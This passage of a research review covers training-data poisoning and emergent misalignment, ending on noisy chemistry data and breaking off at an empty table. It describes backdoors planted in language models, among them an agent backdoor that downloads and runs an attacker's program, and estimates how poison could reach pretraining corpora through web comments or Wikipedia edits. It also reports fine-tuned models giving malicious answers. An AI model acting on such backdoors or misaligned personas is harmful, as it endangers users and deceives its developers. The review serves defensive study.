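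Comparing existing models shows the effect of size, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly increased the model and its clean data together. In their main comparison, larger models may have learned more from each poisoned document while the additional clean text weakened what they learned, so the two effects could have offset each other. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text partly separate these effects. The fourfold difference in clean text changed little at 600 million and 2 billion parameters, but nobody repeated this check at 7 or 13 billion.

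### Why more clean text may not dilute a backdoor

A language model can learn a backdoor from two poisoned tokens in a million, even though Rolnick and colleagues' image networks tolerated 100 random labels for every correct one. This is partly because random errors conflict with one another, while poisoned documents all reinforce the same behavior. It is probably also because no clean examples contradict the backdoor, as in the small regression with a trigger.

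Suppose that m poisoned documents and c clean documents contain the trigger. A model that matches frequencies will show the attacker's behaviour after the trigger with probability

m / (m + c)

If ordinary text never contains the trigger, c is zero and the probability is 1, however many other documents there are. If the attacker instead wants to plant a false claim about a widely used medicine that 100,000 clean documents describe correctly, 250 poisoned documents give a probability of 250/100,250, or 0.25%. Doubling the corpus would roughly double the number of correct documents and halve that probability, but c would stay at zero for a trigger that ordinary text never contains. The poisoning rate should therefore matter for claims about common subjects, while the number of poisoned documents should matter for backdoors with rare triggers. The model still needs enough poisoned documents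 to learn the association, which would explain why 100 failed.

This explanation is an inference that Souly and colleagues didn't test. Their fine-tuning experiments fit it, because nearly all the clean examples they added were harmless instructions unrelated to the backdoor. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

Several studies of text classifiers have tested this more directly by varying how often the trigger occurs in clean data. *BFClass* (2021) used words of different frequencies as triggers and found that the amount of poison needed for 90% success rose almost linearly with the word's frequency, as the formula predicts. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four words of similar meaning at a poisoning rate of 5% and found that rarer words produced stronger backdoors. In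 *BadNL* (2020), rare words had only a slight advantage, but nearly every attack succeeded almost all the time, so there was little room for a difference.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested which triggers still worked after a backdoored model was fine-tuned on clean text. Triggers that occurred often in the clean text were mostly no more likely to stop working than rarer ones, and one of the most common English words still worked as a trigger. However, that word only activated the backdoor when a text contained it many times, so ordinary sentences that used it once or twice may not have contradicted the backdoor.

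Clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples might fail to learn the backdoor, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones for the same task in the same format. If every example contains both the trigger and the attacker's behaviour, the examples don't show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or on something else they have in common, such as the task. Clean examples resolve this ambiguity by showing the task without the trigger or the behaviour. Similarly, in *SilentCall*, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models showed the planted behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

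Experiments with claims about familiar subjects fit the explanation less neatly. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added short texts to pretraining data that favoured one well-known company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model preferred statements in favour of that company to the same statements with the names swapped. They reported poisoning rates, but since each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, one can also work out the number of poisoned tokens:

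| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens produced about the same shift, even when the poisoning rates differed tenfold. Across all 15 combinations of size and rate, the shift rose fairly steadily with the number of poisoned tokens and levelled off near 20 points. Ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus did not seem to dilute the poison, since the larger model would then have shifted less. One possible reason is that few web pages directly say which company is better. The test questions had the same format as the poison, so the models may have learned something narrower than a general preference.

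### Damage to the whole model depends on the rate

The number of poisoned documents is probably the wrong measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, because the poison then competes with all the clean text.

A model with a single parameter w shows what to expect. Let the loss be ½w² on clean data and ½(w − 1)² on poisoned data, so that clean data pull w towards 0 and poison pulls it towards 1. With a poisoning rate of ε, training minimises

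(1 − ε) × ½w² + ε × ½(w − 1)²

and the minimum is at w = ε. The loss on clean data has then risen by ½ε². A rate of 1% adds 0.00005, and a rate of 0.1% adds only a hundredth of that.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that the damage generally grows with the square of the poisoning rate when the loss is smooth and training reaches a well-defined optimum. In their own pretraining runs, however, perplexity on clean text rose as a non-integer power of the poisoning rate, and the exponent changed with model size and training length. They show that such exponents can arise when rare examples carry much of the useful information, as they may in natural language. In that case, a training method that tightly limits the influence of extreme examples discards useful rare ones, but loosening the limit admits more poison. They present the link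 to real language models as a hypothesis.

Halder and colleagues didn't study backdoors, and they used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining a model, companies fine-tune it to follow instructions, then train it further to give good answers and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive both stages to work in the released model.

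In Souly and colleagues' experiments, backdoors weakened with more training but didn't always disappear. After Pythia had learned to switch languages, the researchers continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to say why. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to strings that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so. That would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

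Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught their backdoored models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. They did not test a realistic sequence of later training, and they describe the evidence on persistence as inconclusive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the gibberish backdoor survived later training, but the one that made models obey harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but may contain nothing about gibberish.

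Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to train them as agents that type commands into a computer. This later training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker. In one version, the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. In the other, it was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers.

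With a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the results after all the later training were:

| Parameters | Natural file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. This measure is generous because a rate of 92.7% could result from as little as an 8% chance per attempt, although an attacker may need only one success. On a set of ordinary requests, the agents never produced the command, and they did about as well on standard tests as agents without the backdoor.

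The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and reply. It emerged after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and then changed little, so testing a model only at the end of pretraining could miss it. The content of the poisoned documents also mattered. Documents that stated the association as a fact in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% at the largest size, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations that showed the behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning replaces a learned way of responding more easily than a learned belief. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that documents asserting a false claim can change how a model acts in quite different contexts.

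All three sizes saw the same poison and the same amount of clean text, so only model size can explain the rise from 13.1% to 92.7%. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for preferences between companies. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest (1.3 billion parameters). Ordinary fine-tuning data may contain enough balanced answers to counteract a preference, but are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. No experiment has compared the two kinds of poison in the same models.

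Hu and colleagues' results also show that the figure of 250 documents is far from a general rule. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents containing the rare string, the success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor in a model three times as large. The agents had to learn a more complicated behaviour and keep it through three more stages of training, and it isn't clear which of these made the difference. The 2,500-document result also comes from a single training run, and 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so chance evidently affects figures this small.

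Both studies suggest that greater size alone won't protect a model from poisoning. But even the 13-billion-parameter models are far smaller than the largest in use, so neither study can show what happens at that scale.

### Getting poison into real training data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that it was practical to get poisoned text into training data by editing Wikipedia or by buying expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team estimated an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is well above the 0.1% used in most of the experiments on poisoning rates. However, Wikipedia makes up a smaller part of some newer collections. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

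Graf and colleagues examined comments on ordinary web pages instead. They estimated the chance that a comment would reach the training data by multiplying three figures. About 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments that they inserted into copies of those pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Dolma 3:

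0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They posted nothing on real websites, and they note that some sites may block automated comments in ways their method couldn't detect. Other companies may filter their data differently.

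Combining this estimate with the 250-document threshold is questionable because the two figures describe different kinds of text. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish kind of poison, for which 250 documents were enough, but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

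*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a public campaign to poison AI models that began in January 2026. Its organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. They ask website owners to add hidden links that lead the programs collecting training data to a practically endless supply of poisoned text. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies and that the text consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

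A campaign like this aims at general damage, so the experiments with 250 documents provide little evidence about whether it will succeed. The faulty code has to compete with all the correct code on the web, and bugs that follow no common pattern would largely cancel out, as random errors do. Landymore notes that nobody knows how many websites will take part or how easily AI companies can filter the material out.

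AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Misinformation groups had once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But the summary may have repeated a page it had just retrieved, which wouldn't be data poisoning. Neither article measures the effect of poisoned training data on a deployed model, and no such measurement of these campaigns appears to have been published.

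## Do the effects spread beyond the inserted examples?

The effects of bad examples without a trigger may be harder to confine than those of a backdoor, because the model uses the same parameters for every subject. In some experiments, the damage stayed close to the subject of the bad examples. In others, fine-tuning on faulty computer code led models to praise dictators and recommend crimes.

### False medical articles

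In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how medical misinformation in pretraining data affects a model. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. They inserted such articles into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text.

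One attack targeted 60 medical topics, which appear in the Pile well over 200,000 times each on average. The poisoned models were far more likely to produce misinformation on those topics. They also produced more harmful content than an unpoisoned model on medical topics that the attack hadn't targeted, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. This may be because medical topics overlap, so a false article about one drug also trains the model on false claims about related diseases. Or the models may have learned something more general about how reliable medical text is.

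A smaller attack replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of misinformation only about vaccines. This increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. If the Pile covers vaccines about as often as the average topic in the larger attack, the false articles made up roughly 1% of the text on vaccines, so a small effect isn't surprising.

Common benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* and NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, both report that the poisoned models did as well on them as before. Frequency matching may be one reason. Many medical benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that count only the model's most likely answer, so they can miss a false claim that the model states only occasionally when it writes freely. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that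 compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful.

Inserting a false medical fact into a model need not affect its other answers much. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model largely kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. But they chose the edit to limit side effects, and ordinary training on false articles has no comparable constraint.

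### Neighbouring concepts in image generators

Researchers can measure spread more precisely in image generators, because they can calculate how closely a model associates two words. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets artists poison their own pictures to deter companies from training on them without permission. The tool applies clean-label poisoning to captioned pictures. If a model trains on enough pictures of dogs whose internal features resemble those of cats, it will draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

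Shan and colleagues tested one model trained from scratch on a million captioned images and three pretrained models updated with 100,000 new images. Simply pairing pictures with the wrong captions took 500 to 1,000 examples per concept to work reliably. Nightshade needed about 100, and with 50 it succeeded 70% to 80% of the time.

The number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, as expected when clean data contradict the poison. On average, the attack succeeded with 2% as many poisoned images as clean ones, whereas a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would draw the wrong object about 2% of the time. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of ordinary images and captions, which produce training updates that partly interfere with one another.

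To measure spread, they poisoned one concept at a time in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open model, and tested 2,000 concepts at different distances from it. The figures show how often the model drew something that an automatic classifier did not recognise as the requested concept:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts tested | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
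| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The attack had no measurable effect on the 1,929 distant concepts, since unpoisoned models also failed up to 8% of the time. It did affect near-synonyms, so a user couldn't avoid the poison by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". It also affected some related concepts whose names are not close in meaning. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but not those in the style of Van Gogh.

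Many separate attacks can together damage the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in an image generator with 100 images each, its pictures became worse than those of a generator from 2017, even for prompts that nobody had targeted. But they mixed 25,000 poisoned images with 100,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 20%, which is far higher than a single attack requires.

### Does Nightshade survive countermeasures?

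In Shan and colleagues' own tests, the effect was hard to remove. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones. Discarding images with unusually high loss removed only 47% of the poisoned images, and the rest were more than enough for the attack to work. Replacing all the captions with automatically generated ones also made little difference.

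*LightShed*, a later countermeasure by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), did much better. Anyone can download Nightshade, so they used it to produce poisoned examples and trained a detector on them. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the detector also estimates the alteration in each image and subtracts it, which leaves a picture usable for training.

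Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would still be useful if companies learned to detect it, because companies would then leave the altered images out of their training data. That argument fails if a company can clean the images instead. Updating Nightshade might not solve this. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested version 2.0 of Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style from imitation, and found it no more effective against countermeasures than the previous version.

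### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The image generator drew distant concepts normally after a single attack, but language models can change in ways that seem to have little to do with their training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is the general term for behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

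According to Nadaf's (2026) summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

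Two controls suggest that neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code by itself was responsible. Secure code didn't cause the effect, and insecure code largely stopped causing it when it was requested for teaching purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other topics in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions each about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on any set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user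 who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests responded similarly, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

### How much of the data has to be bad?

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers (1,500 examples) for health but only at 75% (4,500 examples) for code. Because the total was fixed, the share and number of incorrect answers rose together, so the experiment can't show which matters. The share probably matters more here than it does for a backdoor, since the correct answers directly contradicted the incorrect ones.

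Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found a higher threshold. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per run and varied the share of incorrect ones from 10% to 90%. For finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data were incorrect, and for code it didn't appear. However, they describe the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data inconsistently, as insignificant in the results section and dramatic in the conclusion.

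Bad training data can affect a model even when it gives no misaligned answers to general questions. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature linked to misalignment became more active with only 5% bad data, although the models' answers still seemed normal. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of harmful fish recipes (10%, 20% or 30%) and harmless recipes without fish. Neither model gave misaligned answers to general questions, but both gave some when a question mentioned fish or the sea, and more when the share of harmful recipes was higher. The harmless recipes had apparently taught the models to limit misaligned answers to those topics, much as clean examples can make a backdoor more precise.

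A model can learn to give misaligned answers only when a trigger is present, even if its training data contains no harmless examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on bad medical advice, with a trigger in every bad example. When trained without harmless data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Adding harmless data changed these figures little, to 18.5% and 0.5% at the most.

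The choice of bad examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on a selected 5% of a set of bad examples made up to 60% of answers misaligned, compared with 20% for a different 5%. A threshold measured on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

### Models that changed little

Many models seem much less susceptible to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

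Model size can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues, who trained models with 14 billion parameters on bad advice instead of code and got misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found no clear relationship with size. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset. The experiment used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, and this method may have had less effect on that model. All eight models also gave fewer coherent answers, so part of the apparent misalignment may have been a loss of ability.

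Small differences between datasets can mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues reported that in GPT-4o, about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the effect of 6,000 insecure ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found a similarly fast recovery in other models, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were matched, the recovery was no longer almost immediate. It is unclear whether length also affected the GPT-4o result.

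### Why bad advice on one subject might affect others

Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which involve something a model uses for many subjects at once. As a simplified example, suppose that a model's tendency to give harmful answers about a subject is the sum of two numbers, a shared number s that applies to every subject and a second number that applies only to that subject. Both start at 0, and a tendency of 1 means that the answers are fully harmful.

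Now train the model on bad medical advice. Gradient descent raises the shared number and the medical number equally, because each has the same effect on the loss, and stops when both reach ½. The model now gives fully harmful medical advice, but its tendency on law, which it never trained on, has also risen to ½. If the data contain bad examples on m subjects and good examples on k others, the shared number ends at

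s = m / (m + k + 1)

| Training data | Tendency on a subject not in the data |
|---|---|
| Bad examples on one subject | 0.50 |
| Bad on one, good on one other | 0.33 |
| Bad on one, good on eight others | 0.10 |
| Bad on four subjects | 0.80 |

The last row agrees with Nadaf's experiment, in which spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects made a model more broadly misaligned than expected from the combined effects of the separate subjects. The small model may also explain why good examples on one subject can partly reverse the effect of bad examples on another. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, retraining on either secure code or correct health advice made the model's general answers almost normal again, but the model retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice.

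### Shared features

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that real models have something like the shared number. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

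Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Increasing a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which suggests the features come from ordinary pretraining text.

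Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The directions in which its internal activity differed overlapped strongly across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that one can prevent the spread while keeping the narrow behaviour.

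The shared features may not be the same for every kind of bad data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the internal directions that distinguish misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on different datasets. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that a direction found this way may partly reflect the style or content of the answers.

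### An inferred author

A language model learns to predict text written by many kinds of people, so training it on a dataset full of bad answers may shift its predictions towards what the kind of person who gives such answers would write. Someone who knowingly gives a customer insecure code is probably dishonest in other ways, but a teacher who provides the same code for a lesson probably isn't. This would explain why the educational control mattered in the original experiment. It would also fit a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers and found that its written reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

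Nadaf's attempt to confirm the educational control gave a mixed result. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code with an educational request. But after the full training, the educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure ones, so the original difference had disappeared or even reversed. These rates are low and come from a single model much smaller than the largest in use.

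Li, Dai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply replace the model's character. They used each model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 user requests were to the training examples. Requests closer to the bad examples tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told a model in its prompt to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also roughly halved the misalignment on average, although the content stayed the same.

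This resembles the pattern in the image generators, where nearby concepts changed most. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because Li, Dai and colleagues reported it for the layer of each model where it was strongest. More open-ended requests were also closer to the advice datasets, which could explain part of the effect for those datasets, but not for insecure code.

### A simpler general rule

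The rules "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about medicine" fit a set of bad medical advice equally well. Training could favour the first because the model doesn't have to learn when to apply it, much as the small networks in Thesing and colleagues' experiments used the easier of two clues. Li, Dai and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also describes a comparison of training methods meant to prevent the spread, none of which kept the misalignment entirely narrow.

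Other results suggest that models often learn something between a narrow rule and a completely general one. The effect weakened as requests became less similar to the training examples, whereas a completely general rule would affect all requests equally. The models trained on fish recipes learned a condition when harmless examples made it useful, and the models trained with a trigger learned one even without such examples. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the narrow task first, which is also some evidence against the idea that the general rule is always easier to learn.

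These explanations overlap. A general rule may be easy to learn only because pretraining has already produced features that apply to many subjects, and some of those features may represent kinds of author. Several research groups have directly altered shared features in different models, providing fairly strong evidence that changing them can cause or prevent misalignment. It is much less clear that the features represent an author, because the best evidence was a difference between insecure and educational code that did not reappear in Nadaf's trained models.

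## What have experiments in chemistry shown?

Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually rely on one language model to judge another's answers. Errors in chemical data are often easier to confirm, because a chemist can check a record against the rules of chemical bonding, repeat a calculation or rerun a reaction. Chemists have therefore been able to test in some detail which errors harm a model and whether removing them helps. Most of their experiments concern accidental errors, but recent work on backdoors also covers deliberate attacks.

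### Three kinds of prediction

Reaction models predict the result of combining certain substances. Some predict the product, and others predict the yield, which is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the most the starting materials could give. A retrosynthesis model works backwards, from a desired product to starting materials that could make it.

Property models use a molecule's structure to predict something about it, such as whether it is toxic. Their training labels mostly come from laboratory tests.

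A machine-learning potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Simulations use the forces to calculate how the atoms will move. The training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow, so a potential that closely reproduces their results saves a great deal of computing time.

### Why chemical data conflict

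Many reaction datasets come from software that extracts reactions from patent text. *The good, the bad, and the ugly in chemical and biological data* (Rodrigues, 2019) reviews data quality and discusses a collection of over 1.1 million reactions from US patents. Nearly half had no yield. For 47,358 reactions, the yield stated in the text differed by more than 10% from the yield calculated from the quantities in the same description. About 9% of the descriptions reported yields above 100%, which are impossible and often result from extraction errors.

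Whether a record is a good training example can depend on the task. A reaction with a recorded yield of 140% may still list the correct product, so it could be a good example for a model that predicts products but a bad one for a model that predicts yields.

Even accurate yields can conflict. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* notes that patent data mix small trial reactions with larger ones whose conditions chemists have usually optimized. If the records leave out the details that changed the yield, the same inputs appear in the training data with different yields. The prediction that minimizes squared loss is then the average of those yields.

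Databases of molecular properties contain impossible structures and concentrations in the wrong units. A more systematic error comes from poorly soluble molecules, some of which clump together into tiny particles that trap proteins. In laboratory tests, these molecules wrongly appear to block the protein being studied. Rodrigues cites an estimate that up to 7% of the molecules in ChEMBL, a large public database, may do this. These errors are closer to coherent than random, since a model could learn that poorly soluble molecules tend to be active. Rodrigues expects the most trouble where there are few training examples, because the false pattern then stands out more.

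Calculated data can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Lifelong and Universal Machine Learning Potentials for Chemical Reaction Network Explorations*, Eckhoff and Reiher (2025) ran an automated search for reactions starting from hydrogen cyanide and water twice, using a different standard approximation to quantum mechanics each time. One search found 719 compounds and 1,230 reactions, and the other found 880 compounds and 1,500 reactions. A machine learning potential trained on both sets of calculations could receive different energies for the same arrangement of atoms, with nothing in the input to explain the difference.

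### Experimental error and missing failures

Yields are especially hard to predict, and Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, investigated which faults in the data are responsible. According to the news site ChemistryViews, they altered datasets for four common types of reaction in three ways. They artificially increased the experimental error, reduced the selection of experiments (chemists tend to prefer familiar methods), and removed reactions with negative results (chemists tend not to publish failures).

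The added experimental error had the smallest effect on the models, while the missing failures had the largest.

Deleting failed reactions can distort a model's predictions more than adding random errors to every yield. Suppose 100 reactions look alike to a model, and half have a yield of 80% while the other half fail completely. With squared loss, the model predicts the average, 40%. If every yield then gets a random error of typically 10 percentage points, the errors largely cancel, and the average typically shifts by only 10/√100, or one point. If someone deletes the 50 failures instead, the prediction rises to 80%, which is 40 points too high, even though every remaining record is correct.

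Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that, for images, losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones. The loss is worse in the chemistry data because the missing examples all lie at the same end of the scale. Collecting more published reactions wouldn't correct the average if chemists selected those in the same way. A filter for inconsistent examples wouldn't correct it either, because none of the remaining records is wrong, and it could do harm if it removed the few published failures as errors.

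The ranking of the three faults probably depends on how strongly each one was applied, and it may not hold for every kind of experimental error. For example, if a laboratory always overstated its yields by 10 points, the errors wouldn't cancel.

In Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments*, Strieth-Kalthoff argues that failed experiments contain valuable information for people and AI. The team wants chemists to publish their worst results along with their best, and to describe their procedures in a standard format. *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* adds that failures are particularly useful when there are few successful reactions to learn from, because the model then has to extrapolate.

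### Removing reactions that a model keeps forgetting

Collections with millions of reactions are too large for chemists to check by hand. *Unassisted Noise Reduction of Chemical Reaction Data Sets* (Toniato, Schwaller and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for errors without chemical rules, by counting how often a model forgets each training example, as Toneva and colleagues had done with images. Toniato and colleagues expected chemically wrong reactions to be hard to learn and easy to forget, because they don't fit the patterns in the rest of the data.

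The training data came from Pistachio, a commercial collection of reactions extracted from patents. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries left about 2.38 million reactions for training. The model treats a reaction as a translation problem, taking the starting materials as a line of text and outputting the product in the same notation.

Toniato and colleagues trained this model on all the reactions and recorded, after each of 34 passes through the data, which products it predicted correctly. They then ranked the reactions, starting with those the model never got right, followed by those it had forgotten most often. They removed a share from the top of the ranking and trained a new model on the rest.

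The first model learned about 80% of the reactions at some point and never forgot 70% of those. It had particular trouble with two categories that contain many known errors: reactions that match no standard type, and resolutions, which separate the mirror-image forms of a molecule. Software often fails to extract the details that distinguish those forms.

The new models gave these results on a common set of test reactions:

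| Share removed | Reactions left for training | Correct product as first guess | Correct product in first two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
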